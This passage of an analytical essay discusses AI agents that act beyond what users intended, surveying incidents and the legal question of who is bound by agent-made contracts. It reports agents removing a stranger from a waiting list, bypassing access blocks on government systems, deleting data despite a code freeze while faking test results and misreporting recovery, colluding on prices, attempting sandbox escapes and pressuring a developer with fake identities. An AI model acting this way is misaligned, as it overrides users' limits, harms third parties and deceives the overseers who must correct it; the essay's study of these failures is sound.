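Visitors preferred the tour they hadn't asked for but were less satisfied with the robot for choosing it. Cantucci and colleagues see this as a sign of the conflict that the theory predicts. They may be right, but the question about the robot's choice favored literal help because it asked visitors to compare the choice with the tastes they had described, which the literal tour matched by design. A follow-up analysis also found the improvement in tour ratings only among visitors who had the critical tour first. And because a disappointing virtual tour wastes only a few minutes, people may be less likely to welcome an unrequested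 change when more is at stake, as in the sale of their car.

An agent's well-meant initiative explains only some of the outcomes that users do not foresee. Recent cases suggest that users can also be surprised when an instruction leaves a gap, when an agent pursues a goal by means the user would have refused, when it ignores a limit the user stated, or when it interacts with other agents. More than one of these can occur in a single case.

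### A gap in the instruction: the gym waiting list

In August 2026, news spread about Andrew, an Australian who works for an AI company and had asked his agent to book him into a popular morning class at his gym. The agent was OpenClaw, the program that had emptied Summer Yue's inbox, running on Anthropic's Claude. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, it first offered to book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew then asked if there was a way to move him up the waiting list for a class later that week. The agent removed the person in first place and reported that Andrew had moved from fourth to third.

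Andrew told it to put the person back, but it couldn't. It apologized, and at his request it drafted an email to tell the software's maker about the flaw it had used. (Accounts differ on the early booking. The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* has the agent making it, not just offering to.)

Andrew's message left at least two things unclear. Asking *whether* there is a way can be a question or a polite request, and the agent treated it as a request. He also hadn't said what the agent could do to other people. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) asks whether he was supposed to request a class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list". That wording would probably have helped, but it is easy to think of only now that the agent has done both.

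A receptionist who got the same message would have understood that other people's places weren't available. People fill this sort of gap without noticing it, much as the human mover in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example walks around the vase. Andrew would surely have refused the removal if the agent had asked him, so the surprise also came from the agent not asking.

The removal was easier to foresee than the early booking. Before Andrew asked about the waiting list, the agent had told him it could get around the gym's booking limit, which was some evidence of how it might treat the gym's other rules. He later called the experience "a warning signal to use it responsibly".

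*A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. In July 2026, one of those pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form with a false tip that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Filling in a form is an obvious example task for a page that has one, and the instruction apparently didn't do enough to stop the model from treating real pages as exercises.

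### Means the user would have refused: the Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending had trouble finding the figures. It entered non-public parts of a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and accessed three other government systems, according to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*. The portal holds totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and other systems hold the individual claims. Mint reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. OpenAI was running the model internally, so it was both the developer and the user whose wishes the agent went against.

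The agent pursued the goal it had been given, but the main problem was how it responded to blocks while looking for the information, rather than a vague goal. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". When instructions leave something out, an agent usually has only those instructions and its general knowledge to go on. Here, the blocks also showed what the systems' owners allowed. An agent that can plan a research project should be able to recognise this without a rule from its user. It could then have reported that it couldn't find the figures.

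The Australian government has also criticized OpenAI for taking almost three months to notify it.

### Disregard of a stated limit: the Replit database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building a prototype with a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people develop software online. He had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes during a *code freeze*, a period when nobody may change the software, and had written key limits in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives from a live database. According to Huang, it also created 4,000 records of nonexistent users and wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent also produced fake test results, and its false claim about recovery delayed the repair.

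A clearer instruction probably wouldn't have helped, since Lemkin had already given a clear one several times. Why the agent then invented users is less certain. Huang describes this as an attempt to cover the damage, and it may have been. But a coding agent might also fill an empty database with made-up entries to get a program working, and the public accounts don't rule this out.

Other agents have deleted databases without such an obvious breach of instructions. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task, though an AI system wrote that summary.

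In July 2026, the engineer Bruno Lemos asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to generate sample data for tests on his own machine. The agent ran the tests and then cleaned up by emptying the users table. But the address the project listed for its test database pointed to the live database, according to the AI Incident Database. Cleaning up after a test is normal, and the agent seems to have mistaken the live database for the test one. OpenAI later acknowledged reports of unauthorized deletions and said it was adding safeguards.

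### Interaction with other agents: prices nobody agreed on

Several agents can produce a surprising result together even if each one follows its instructions. The best-studied example is *algorithmic collusion*, in which pricing programs keep prices high although nobody told them to cooperate.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated markets in which the sellers were programs using *Q-learning*, a simple method in which a program tries different actions, keeps a running estimate of the reward from each one in each situation, and gradually settles on the best. The programs couldn't communicate. In the standard version with two sellers, each saw the previous round's prices before choosing its next price.

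Each unit cost the sellers 1. Competing sellers would charge about 1.47 and earn about 0.22 each per round, while sellers acting together as a monopoly would charge about 1.92 and earn about 0.34 each. Calvano and colleagues measured where the programs ended up between these two points:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Δ measures a seller's average profit on a scale from 0, the profit under full competition, to 1, the monopoly profit that a perfect cartel would earn. With two sellers, the programs typically reached a Δ between 0.7 and 0.9. In the standard version, Δ fell from about 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

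The programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. If both sellers charge the monopoly price, one of them can cut its price to about 1.66 and earn 0.41 instead of 0.34 for a round. But if the cut leads to even one round at the competitive price, that seller earns only 0.22 in that round and loses more than it gained. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and prices then climbed back over the following rounds. A Kasbah agent couldn't have learned this because its price curve was fixed.

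Q-learning needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to keep prices above the competitive level, so a shop that changed its prices once a day would need centuries. Language models are much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of agents based on GPT-4 into a market very similar to the one used for Q-learning. Each run lasted 300 rounds, and there were 21 runs for each of two prompts. Both prompts told the agents to maximize long-run profit. The first added that they shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability, and the second reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually sells more of the product. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, and higher with the first. The agents' notes to themselves suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars.

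A shop owner could easily write either prompt without thinking about collusion. Checking the agent's actions one at a time wouldn't reveal the collusion either, because each action is an ordinary price. The owner may welcome the extra profit, which customers pay for, so whether the outcome is unwanted depends on whether we consider the owner's wishes or the customers'.

The size of the effect in real markets is uncertain. Both experiments used simulated customers, and few real markets have two sellers whose costs never change. GPT-4 is also several generations old. But the difference between the two prompts suggests that users would struggle to foresee the effect of their wording, even when each prompt sounds like normal business advice.

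### How common are such cases?

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case on two scales, which its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes. *Overreach* is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope and limits the user intended. *Deceptiveness* covers what the agent did to avoid detection or hide the evidence, such as lying to the user.

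Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs in any of the incidents, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all.

METR took 18 of the incidents from its own tests of models' capabilities, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies anonymously shared the other two. METR excluded tests designed to provoke bad behavior. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 graded each incident's severity within its tier.

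These 44 cases can't be turned into a rate, because METR doesn't count how many tasks agents completed without trouble. It found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only those that seemed most interesting. Almost half of the database comes from Anthropic, which may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. METR also can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. Because the database covers only knowing overreach, it isn't meant to include honest mistakes like the one with Lemos's users. Judging by the sources of the 44 cases, it doesn't include the gym, Medicare or Replit cases either.

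The Loss of Control Observatory, which the British government backs, recorded more than 300 incidents of agents misbehaving in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year. The Observatory relies on posts on X by people who are mostly software developers, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). It therefore misses incidents that users don't notice or don't post about. The number may have risen in July because agents misbehaved more, because more people used them, or because more people were looking for misbehavior after the attack on Hugging Face became news that month.

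A few developers and testers have published figures that include the number of attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Live Science. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in more than 141,000 runs, the Associated Press reports. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it, in 1.5% of certain tests.

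| Tester | What counted as an incident | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | An unsanctioned action in the real world during a cybersecurity test | 8.2% |
| Anthropic, first review | A break-in at an outside organization during a cybersecurity test | About 0.002% |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 | An attempt to escape the sandbox when the task couldn't be completed otherwise | 1.5% |

The highest rate is almost 4,000 times the lowest. Much of this gap must come from differences in the tasks, the models and the definition of an incident. None of these figures estimates how often an agent goes wrong when someone asks it to book a gym class. But even a low rate can produce many incidents, because companies run hundreds of thousands of tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which caused no known harm outside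 the companies.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI called off the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in telling the user what kind of work it had done. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said the model had made leaps in completing tasks, but the company had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior.

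Overstepping and poor reporting make each other worse. A user can often correct an agent that oversteps if it reports accurately what it did, and can tolerate vague reports from an agent that never oversteps. If an agent both oversteps and reports poorly, the user may not find out that there is anything to correct. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, argues for this reason that oversight has to use records the agent can't change, not the agent's own account.

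The case of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a model can get better at completing tasks without becoming reliable enough at staying within its authorization. Jain compared the model with OpenAI's standard, which the company may have been applying more strictly after a summer of incidents, so the case doesn't show that Astra was worse at this than the models before it.

### Poor instructions or a bad disposition?

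Poor instructions may explain these cases, or the agent's own disposition may. Degioanni favors the first explanation, at least for many cases. He thinks much of what people call autonomy is really "agents filling in the blanks we leave for them".

The police tip supports him, since a model that had to perform tasks on random pages was bound to reach one where it shouldn't. Some of the AI Security Institute's tests also support him, because the testers had made the goal difficult or impossible to reach as intended. Critics of the industry similarly blame many of the break-ins on the companies' own security lapses. Some users may even prefer to leave a gap in their instructions. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people asked for more cheating when they didn't have to spell it out.

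If this explanation is right, supplying the missing instruction should stop the behavior. Lemkin had supplied it beforehand, and the agent deleted his data anyway. A more striking example involves Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that the AI Security Institute told to break into a simulated network. The model instead created fake identities to pressure a real software developer into accepting harmful code. Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people.

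That is strong evidence that the model is disposed to persist, though it had been told to attack something. Anthropic also says its newer models are less likely to do such things. If the newer models got the same instructions, a difference in behavior would have to come from the models.

The two explanations often apply to the same case, because a gap in the instructions explains why the agent had a choice, while the agent's disposition helps explain what it chose. Andrew's message would have left a receptionist with the same choice, but few receptionists would have removed a stranger from the list, so his wording alone doesn't adequately explain the incident. The agent need not have been hostile to anyone, since an agent that cares too much about finishing the task, or too little about everyone else, would behave the same way.

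Neither explanation fits the case of Lemos's database well. His request was reasonable, and the agent was trying to do a normal job with the wrong address. A better disposition might have led it to check the address first, but even a careful and loyal agent can act on false information.

Outsiders often can't tell which explanation is right. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that incident reports rely mostly on public information, which leaves out material such as the agent's written reasoning and browser history. Without these, investigators of the Replit case can't easily tell whether the agent had lost track of the code freeze or had considered it and gone ahead. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to investigate the causes of serious incidents, with independent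 researchers leading or reviewing the work. METR says these researchers should be able to run the models involved and analyze the training data. They could then repeat a case with one sentence of the instruction changed, which would separate the effect of the wording from that of the model much better than news reports can.

### What clarifying questions can prevent

The stranger would probably have kept their place on the waiting list if the agent had asked Andrew a clarifying question that mentioned the method, such as "I can only move you up by removing someone else. Should I?" If the agent had asked only "Should I move you up the list?", Andrew would probably have said yes, and his answer would have looked like approval of a removal the question hadn't mentioned.

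Asking about everything would bring back the work that the user wanted to avoid, so the agent has to decide when a question is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the user would object to an action, H the harm if the agent takes it anyway, and c the cost of interrupting the user. If the user can be relied on to answer correctly, asking is worthwhile when

pH > c

If removing the stranger does $200 worth of harm and interrupting Andrew costs him 50 cents, the agent should ask when it thinks there is more than a 0.25% chance that he would object. But the agent estimates both the chance and the harm itself. If it puts the chance at 0.1%, or doesn't count harm to strangers, it won't ask.

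Questions help most when the agent detects its own uncertainty and the user knows the answer. In Lemos's case, the agent apparently detected no uncertainty about which database it was using, so nothing prompted it to ask. In the Replit case, Lemkin had already answered the question, but the agent did not act on his answer. An account without permission to delete would have protected both Lemos and Lemkin, as it would have protected Yue's inbox.

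Asking the owner questions helps even less when the surprise comes from how several agents interact. Suppose the two pricing agents each ask their owners, "Should I keep the price at 1.90, since a cut might start a price war?" Each owner sees a sensible question about one shop and says yes. The high price depends on what both agents do, but neither owner knows what the other agent asked or how the other owner answered.

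## Who answers for an action the user did not choose

Suppose the camera agent sells the user's camera to a dealer for $250 while the user is asleep. The dealer will expect to receive the camera. The user may object that they had never heard of the dealer, never saw the price and would have refused it. A contract normally requires an agreement between two parties, but in most of the United States one can exist here even though the user was unaware of the sale. It is less clear why the contract should bind the user, and whether it still should when nobody could have predicted what the agent would do.

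The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that the District of Columbia and every US state except New York have adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Section 14, as worded in Minnesota's version (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Automated Transactions*), two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An agent can also form a contract with a person, for example when the person presses a button knowing that this will complete the purchase.

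Section 14 allows a contract to be formed but doesn't settle who is bound by it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but it requires the agent's action to be "legally attributable" to the person it would bind, a condition the AI company TinyFish quotes in a post. Section 14 also leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law. A user who wants to escape a bad sale can therefore argue that the agent's action wasn't theirs, or that it was theirs but was based on a mistake.

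### Why the sale might bind the user

The simplest reason to hold the user responsible is that the agent is a tool. Dahiyat (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, explains that software has no legal capacity of its own, so the law can treat it only as an instrument of whoever uses it. He cites a 1933 US case in which the court found that a vending machine could conclude a sale without its owner's supervision. This reasoning works well when the owner has set the price, but less well when an agent picks the buyer, the price and the moment of sale, because the user made none of those choices.

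Another argument, which *Law and software agents* traces to the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor, is that whoever agrees to the means also agrees to the consequences. Under this argument, the sale binds the user because they chose to let an agent make contracts for them, whether or not they wanted these particular terms. This suits open delegation better, since it doesn't require the user to know the agent's strategy. But it needs a limit, because someone who asks an agent to sell a camera hasn't agreed to the sale of their car, even if the agent has access to the car's papers.

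In *Cognitive Automata and the Law*, Sartor (2009) argues that an agent's own cognitive states can count in law. He adopts the *intentional stance*, on which it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to a system if that is the best way to understand its behavior. These states matter legally when users let agents make choices based on the agents' own knowledge and don't review those choices, though the agent still has no rights or duties. In an earlier working paper, Sartor (2006) concludes that the law could recognize agents as able to act as their users' representatives.

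This matters if the camera agent detects a cracked lens in the seller's photos but describes the camera as flawless, and the seller hasn't looked at the lens in years. Nobody knowingly lied to the buyer if only human knowledge counts, but the buyer may be able to use the ordinary rules on fraud against the seller if the agent's knowledge counts too.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, take nearly the opposite approach. They argue that current AI agents don't have intentions in the way people do, so a law that depends on intention might let people escape liability by using AI. They would apply objective standards, which compare conduct with a benchmark such as reasonable care, regardless of intent. They would hold the people who design, deploy and use the programs responsible. A court would then ask whether the seller took reasonable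 care over the description, whether or not the agent "knew" about the crack.

Ayres and Balkin's approach also covers people outside the contract, such as the stranger whom the agent removed from the gym's waiting list. That person had no agreement with the agent's user, so rules about forming contracts don't help them. Sartor's approach is more useful to a buyer who has to prove knowledge, but a court would need reliable evidence of what the agent had detected, and a language model's explanation of its own behavior isn't reliable evidence.

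*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. It separates the question of intent from legal status, so a court could attribute intent to a system without making it a legal person.

### When nobody could have predicted the agent

Dahiyat thinks holding the user fully responsible causes little difficulty when the agent is simple. The user or programmer fixes the strategy and general conditions in advance, so a failure can usually be traced to a human mistake in the program or settings. For example, responsibility would be easy to assign if a Kasbah seller entered the wrong lowest price.

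He finds the same rule less convincing for advanced agents. Users probably won't know which strategies these agents will follow or where they will operate. The agents' own experience partly determines what they do, so even their programmers can't predict their behavior in every situation. His examples include an agent that sells shares it should have bought and one that corrupts somebody's database while collecting information. He questions whether the law should automatically hold the user responsible, and proposes different standards for software that acts automatically under supervision and software that acts autonomously without it.

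The usual argument for holding the user responsible is that the user chose the agent and gains from it, while the other party did neither. This is persuasive for contracts, because a right to cancel unexpected deals would be worth a lot of money. Suppose cameras are worth $350 and an agent sells half of them for $250 and half for $450. A user who has to honour every sale gets $350 on average. A user who could cancel each $250 sale as unexpected and try again would eventually get $450 for every camera. Buyers would be left with only their bad deals, so sensible buyers would stop dealing with agents or offer them less.

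The reply is weaker as a judgment about blame. A user can choose an agent without being able to tell it from a worse one, and most participants in Anthropic's market apparently did not notice the difference. But somebody has to bear the loss, and the dealer had even less chance to inspect the agent. Dahiyat's objection seems more relevant to what the user can later recover from the developer than to whether the dealer gets the camera.

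### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal considered the problem of unexpected terms in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and supplied about 98% of its *market-making* trades, which are standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. B2C2, a smaller market-maker on the exchange, used software that traded with very little human involvement.

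On April 13, 2017, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make a related update to its own trading program. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders for Ether in exchange for Bitcoin. Over the next six days, the existing orders dwindled. Quoine's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ether might be unable to repay it. Without contacting them, it placed orders on their behalf to buy Ether at the best price available.

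B2C2's software needed existing orders to calculate its prices. In case the market was empty, B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether. With almost no other orders left, the software offered Ether at about that price, and the customers' orders were filled. The market rate was around 0.04 Bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 Bitcoin for 309 Ether that would normally have sold for about 12 Bitcoin.

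Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although completed orders were irreversible under its terms, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's main defense was *unilateral mistake*, which can let a mistaken party escape a contract if the other party knew about the mistake. In Singapore, the stricter common-law version requires that the mistake be about a term of the contract and that the other party actually knew of it. A more flexible version comes from *equity*, a body of rules that courts developed to prevent unfair results. It can apply if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and also behaved unconscionably.

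The judges rejected the defense by four to one. They thought the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades. But they also considered what B2C2 had known, which required them to decide whose knowledge counted, because no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

The majority looked to the programmer's knowledge because the software was *deterministic*. It always gave the same output for the same input, and could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The trial judge had asked what Boonen knew when he wrote the relevant code. The majority also considered what he learned after that, up to the moment of each contract. If he had learned of the problem on April 18 and let the software run to profit from it, that knowledge would have counted. Deliberately ignoring the obvious might have counted too, since courts can treat it as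 actual knowledge.

On this test, the defense could succeed only if Boonen, when he wrote the program, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and was acting to exploit that mistake. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions. Boonen had even lowered the fallback price twice, the second time from 50 Bitcoin to 10. The defense therefore failed. The majority overturned a separate ruling that Quoine had held the Bitcoin on trust for B2C2, and the amount of damages was still to be decided.

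### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, wanted to ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He considered the answer obvious, since at 6:15 the next morning Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority disregarded the email because it came after the contracts. Mance, who wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", thought this let B2C2 keep a windfall only because its staff had been asleep.

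The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade by algorithm without reserving a right to review the results. If a court imagined them meeting on a trading floor first, it would give them a right they had never bargained for, to check the terms before trading. Certainty also matters because automated traders pass goods on quickly. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already used nine other exchanges to sell almost a third of the Bitcoin. Mance wanted the contracts to be *voidable*, so that a court could cancel them but could refuse if cancelling would harm an innocent third party.

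Mance's test seems better for errors this large. Under the majority's test, a programmer can nearly always imagine some unusual market in which a sane person would pay the fallback price, and so lacks the required knowledge. Mance's test would be harder to apply to a price twice the market rate, which might be a mistake or just a bad deal. The dispute would also have been much smaller if the exchange's orders had included a price limit, because the software bought at the best available price, however high.

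### Agents that form their own plans

The majority's reasoning depends on B2C2's software always responding to the same input in the same way, and on a person having written the rule that produced the response. If a developer removes the randomness from a language-model agent's output, the agent may also respond to the same input in the same way every time, but no one will have decided beforehand what it should offer for a used lens.

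Suppose a seller's agent mistakenly lists a $400 lens at $40. A user has told their own agent to buy useful lenses at good prices. The user's agent writes in its notes that the listing is probably an error, then buys the lens immediately. The user is asleep, and the developer has never heard of the lens. Neither planned to exploit such mistakes. A court that considered only what people knew before the sale would probably find that nobody knew of the mistake, even though the agent had described it in its notes.

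The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The majority's extension to knowledge gained later helps in some cases. A user who reads the agent's notes before the purchase and lets it continue has relevant knowledge, even if someone else wrote the program. This gives a user who wants to keep favourable deals a reason not to read the notes, and the rule against wilful blindness counters this only if the user already suspects something.

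### The UNCITRAL model law

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) approved its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a text that countries can enact. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide. The Model Law covers deterministic and non-deterministic systems. Like section 14 of the American act, it prevents anyone from denying a contract's validity solely because no human reviewed what the system did.

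Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an action. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't change this. According to the guide, that person should be the one with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its parameters and who benefited. The user doesn't have to know about the system's individual operations.

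Article 8 limits the effect of an unexpected action, but countries can leave it out. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side can't rely on the action if both of these conditions hold:

- The party responsible for the system couldn't reasonably have expected the action.
- The other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this party didn't expect it.

If the camera agent sells a $350 camera for $3.50, the buyer should realise that something is wrong and probably can't insist on delivery. If it sells the camera for $250, the user may be just as surprised, but a dealer buying it would have no reason to know that. Article 8 therefore protects users from absurd terms but does little to protect them from an agent's poor strategy. A broad instruction also makes it harder to meet the first condition, that the user could not reasonably have expected the sale,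 because someone who told an agent to sell "however you think best" could reasonably have expected a wide range of sales.

Article 8 doesn't clearly settle a case like *Quoine*. The customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. Whether B2C2 ought to have known this depends on whether the reasonable person is watching the trade, as Mance imagined, or asleep in Boonen's position. The exchange's irreversibility clause might also count as an agreement to the contrary. UNCITRAL considered a general rule for inferring a user's state of mind from a system's design and operation, but left the matter to judges.

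The different approaches would treat the $40 lens roughly as follows, assuming that a court extended the *Quoine* majority's test to language models:

| Approach | Whose knowledge matters | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| *Quoine* majority | The programmer or the person running the agent, up to the sale | The sale stands |
| Mance's dissent | A reasonable trader who learns of the sale | The seller can cancel if no third party would suffer |
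| Sartor | The agent itself | The seller can probably cancel |
| Article 8 | The buyer, including what they ought to have known | Depends on whether a court imagines the buyer awake |

The European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) drafts terms for businesses, but the institute had not approved them as of May 2026. Agreed terms could spare courts much of the argument about hypothetical traders, though someone selling a single used camera is unlikely to negotiate any.

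### Should liability fall as control falls?

The tests for lost control include whether the user could predict a strategy, see it in time or change it. If they couldn't, it seems unfair to hold them fully responsible for it. Their liability could instead be proportional to the control they had. Dahiyat's graded standards are similar, although they depend on the type of software and not on how closely a particular user watched it.

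A rule that made users liable in proportion to their control would reward them for giving it up. Suppose two people use the same agent, and each has a sale that causes a $1,000 loss. One reads the agent's messages and could have stopped the sale, so she pays the full $1,000. The other turned off notifications and pays only $300. A better rule would base liability on the control that a user could reasonably have kept. Someone who didn't bother to set a simple spending limit would get no reduction, while someone whose agent disregarded the limit might.

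Even this rule works better for harm than for contracts. A dealer can't see how closely the user supervises an agent, and the price of a camera shouldn't depend on it. It makes more sense to treat the user's sale as valid, apart from obvious errors, and decide separately whether the developer should compensate the user. The model law allows this because it doesn't affect any claim the user has against the system's provider.

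### What remains for the developer

Developers can prevent some losses that users can't. Suppose a million people use an agent that has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing its user a $5,000 loss. The total expected loss is $500,000 a year, but each user's share is only 50 cents, so investigating isn't worth a user's time. The developer could spend $200,000 on a change that prevents 80% of the losses, or $400,000 a year. If users bear all the losses and can't tell safe agents from unsafe ones, the developer has little financial reason to make the change.

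Ayres and Balkin therefore want the law to make AI companies bear the costs of the risks they impose, through rules on how they design, train and deploy their programs. But if developers paid for every loss, users would have less reason to set a price floor or withhold permission to delete files. A sensible division would leave users with losses that result from permissions they knowingly gave or that they could easily have prevented by setting a limit. Developers would pay when an agent ignores a clear limit, as Replit's agent did, or when a setting misleads users. The question of dividing losses did not arise in the Medicare case because OpenAI was both developer and user.

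More companies may be involved than these two. Jones Walker, a law firm, says Gervais and Nay's approach could attribute an AI system's conduct to developers, deployers, integrators and users, among others. The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. She argues that the problem is enforcement, and that legal personhood for agents is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve it. If an agent sells a stranger's camera through a stolen account, declaring its user liable won't help the buyer unless someone can identify the user.

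A user with a good claim against a known developer still has to prove it. Dahiyat warns that a consumer may find it nearly impossible to locate the fault in an advanced agent or show that anyone was negligent. Logs could show whether the agent received a price limit and ignored it, but the developer may be the only one who has them. UNCITRAL considered a duty to disclose information about automated systems, such as records of their operation, but left the matter to other laws.
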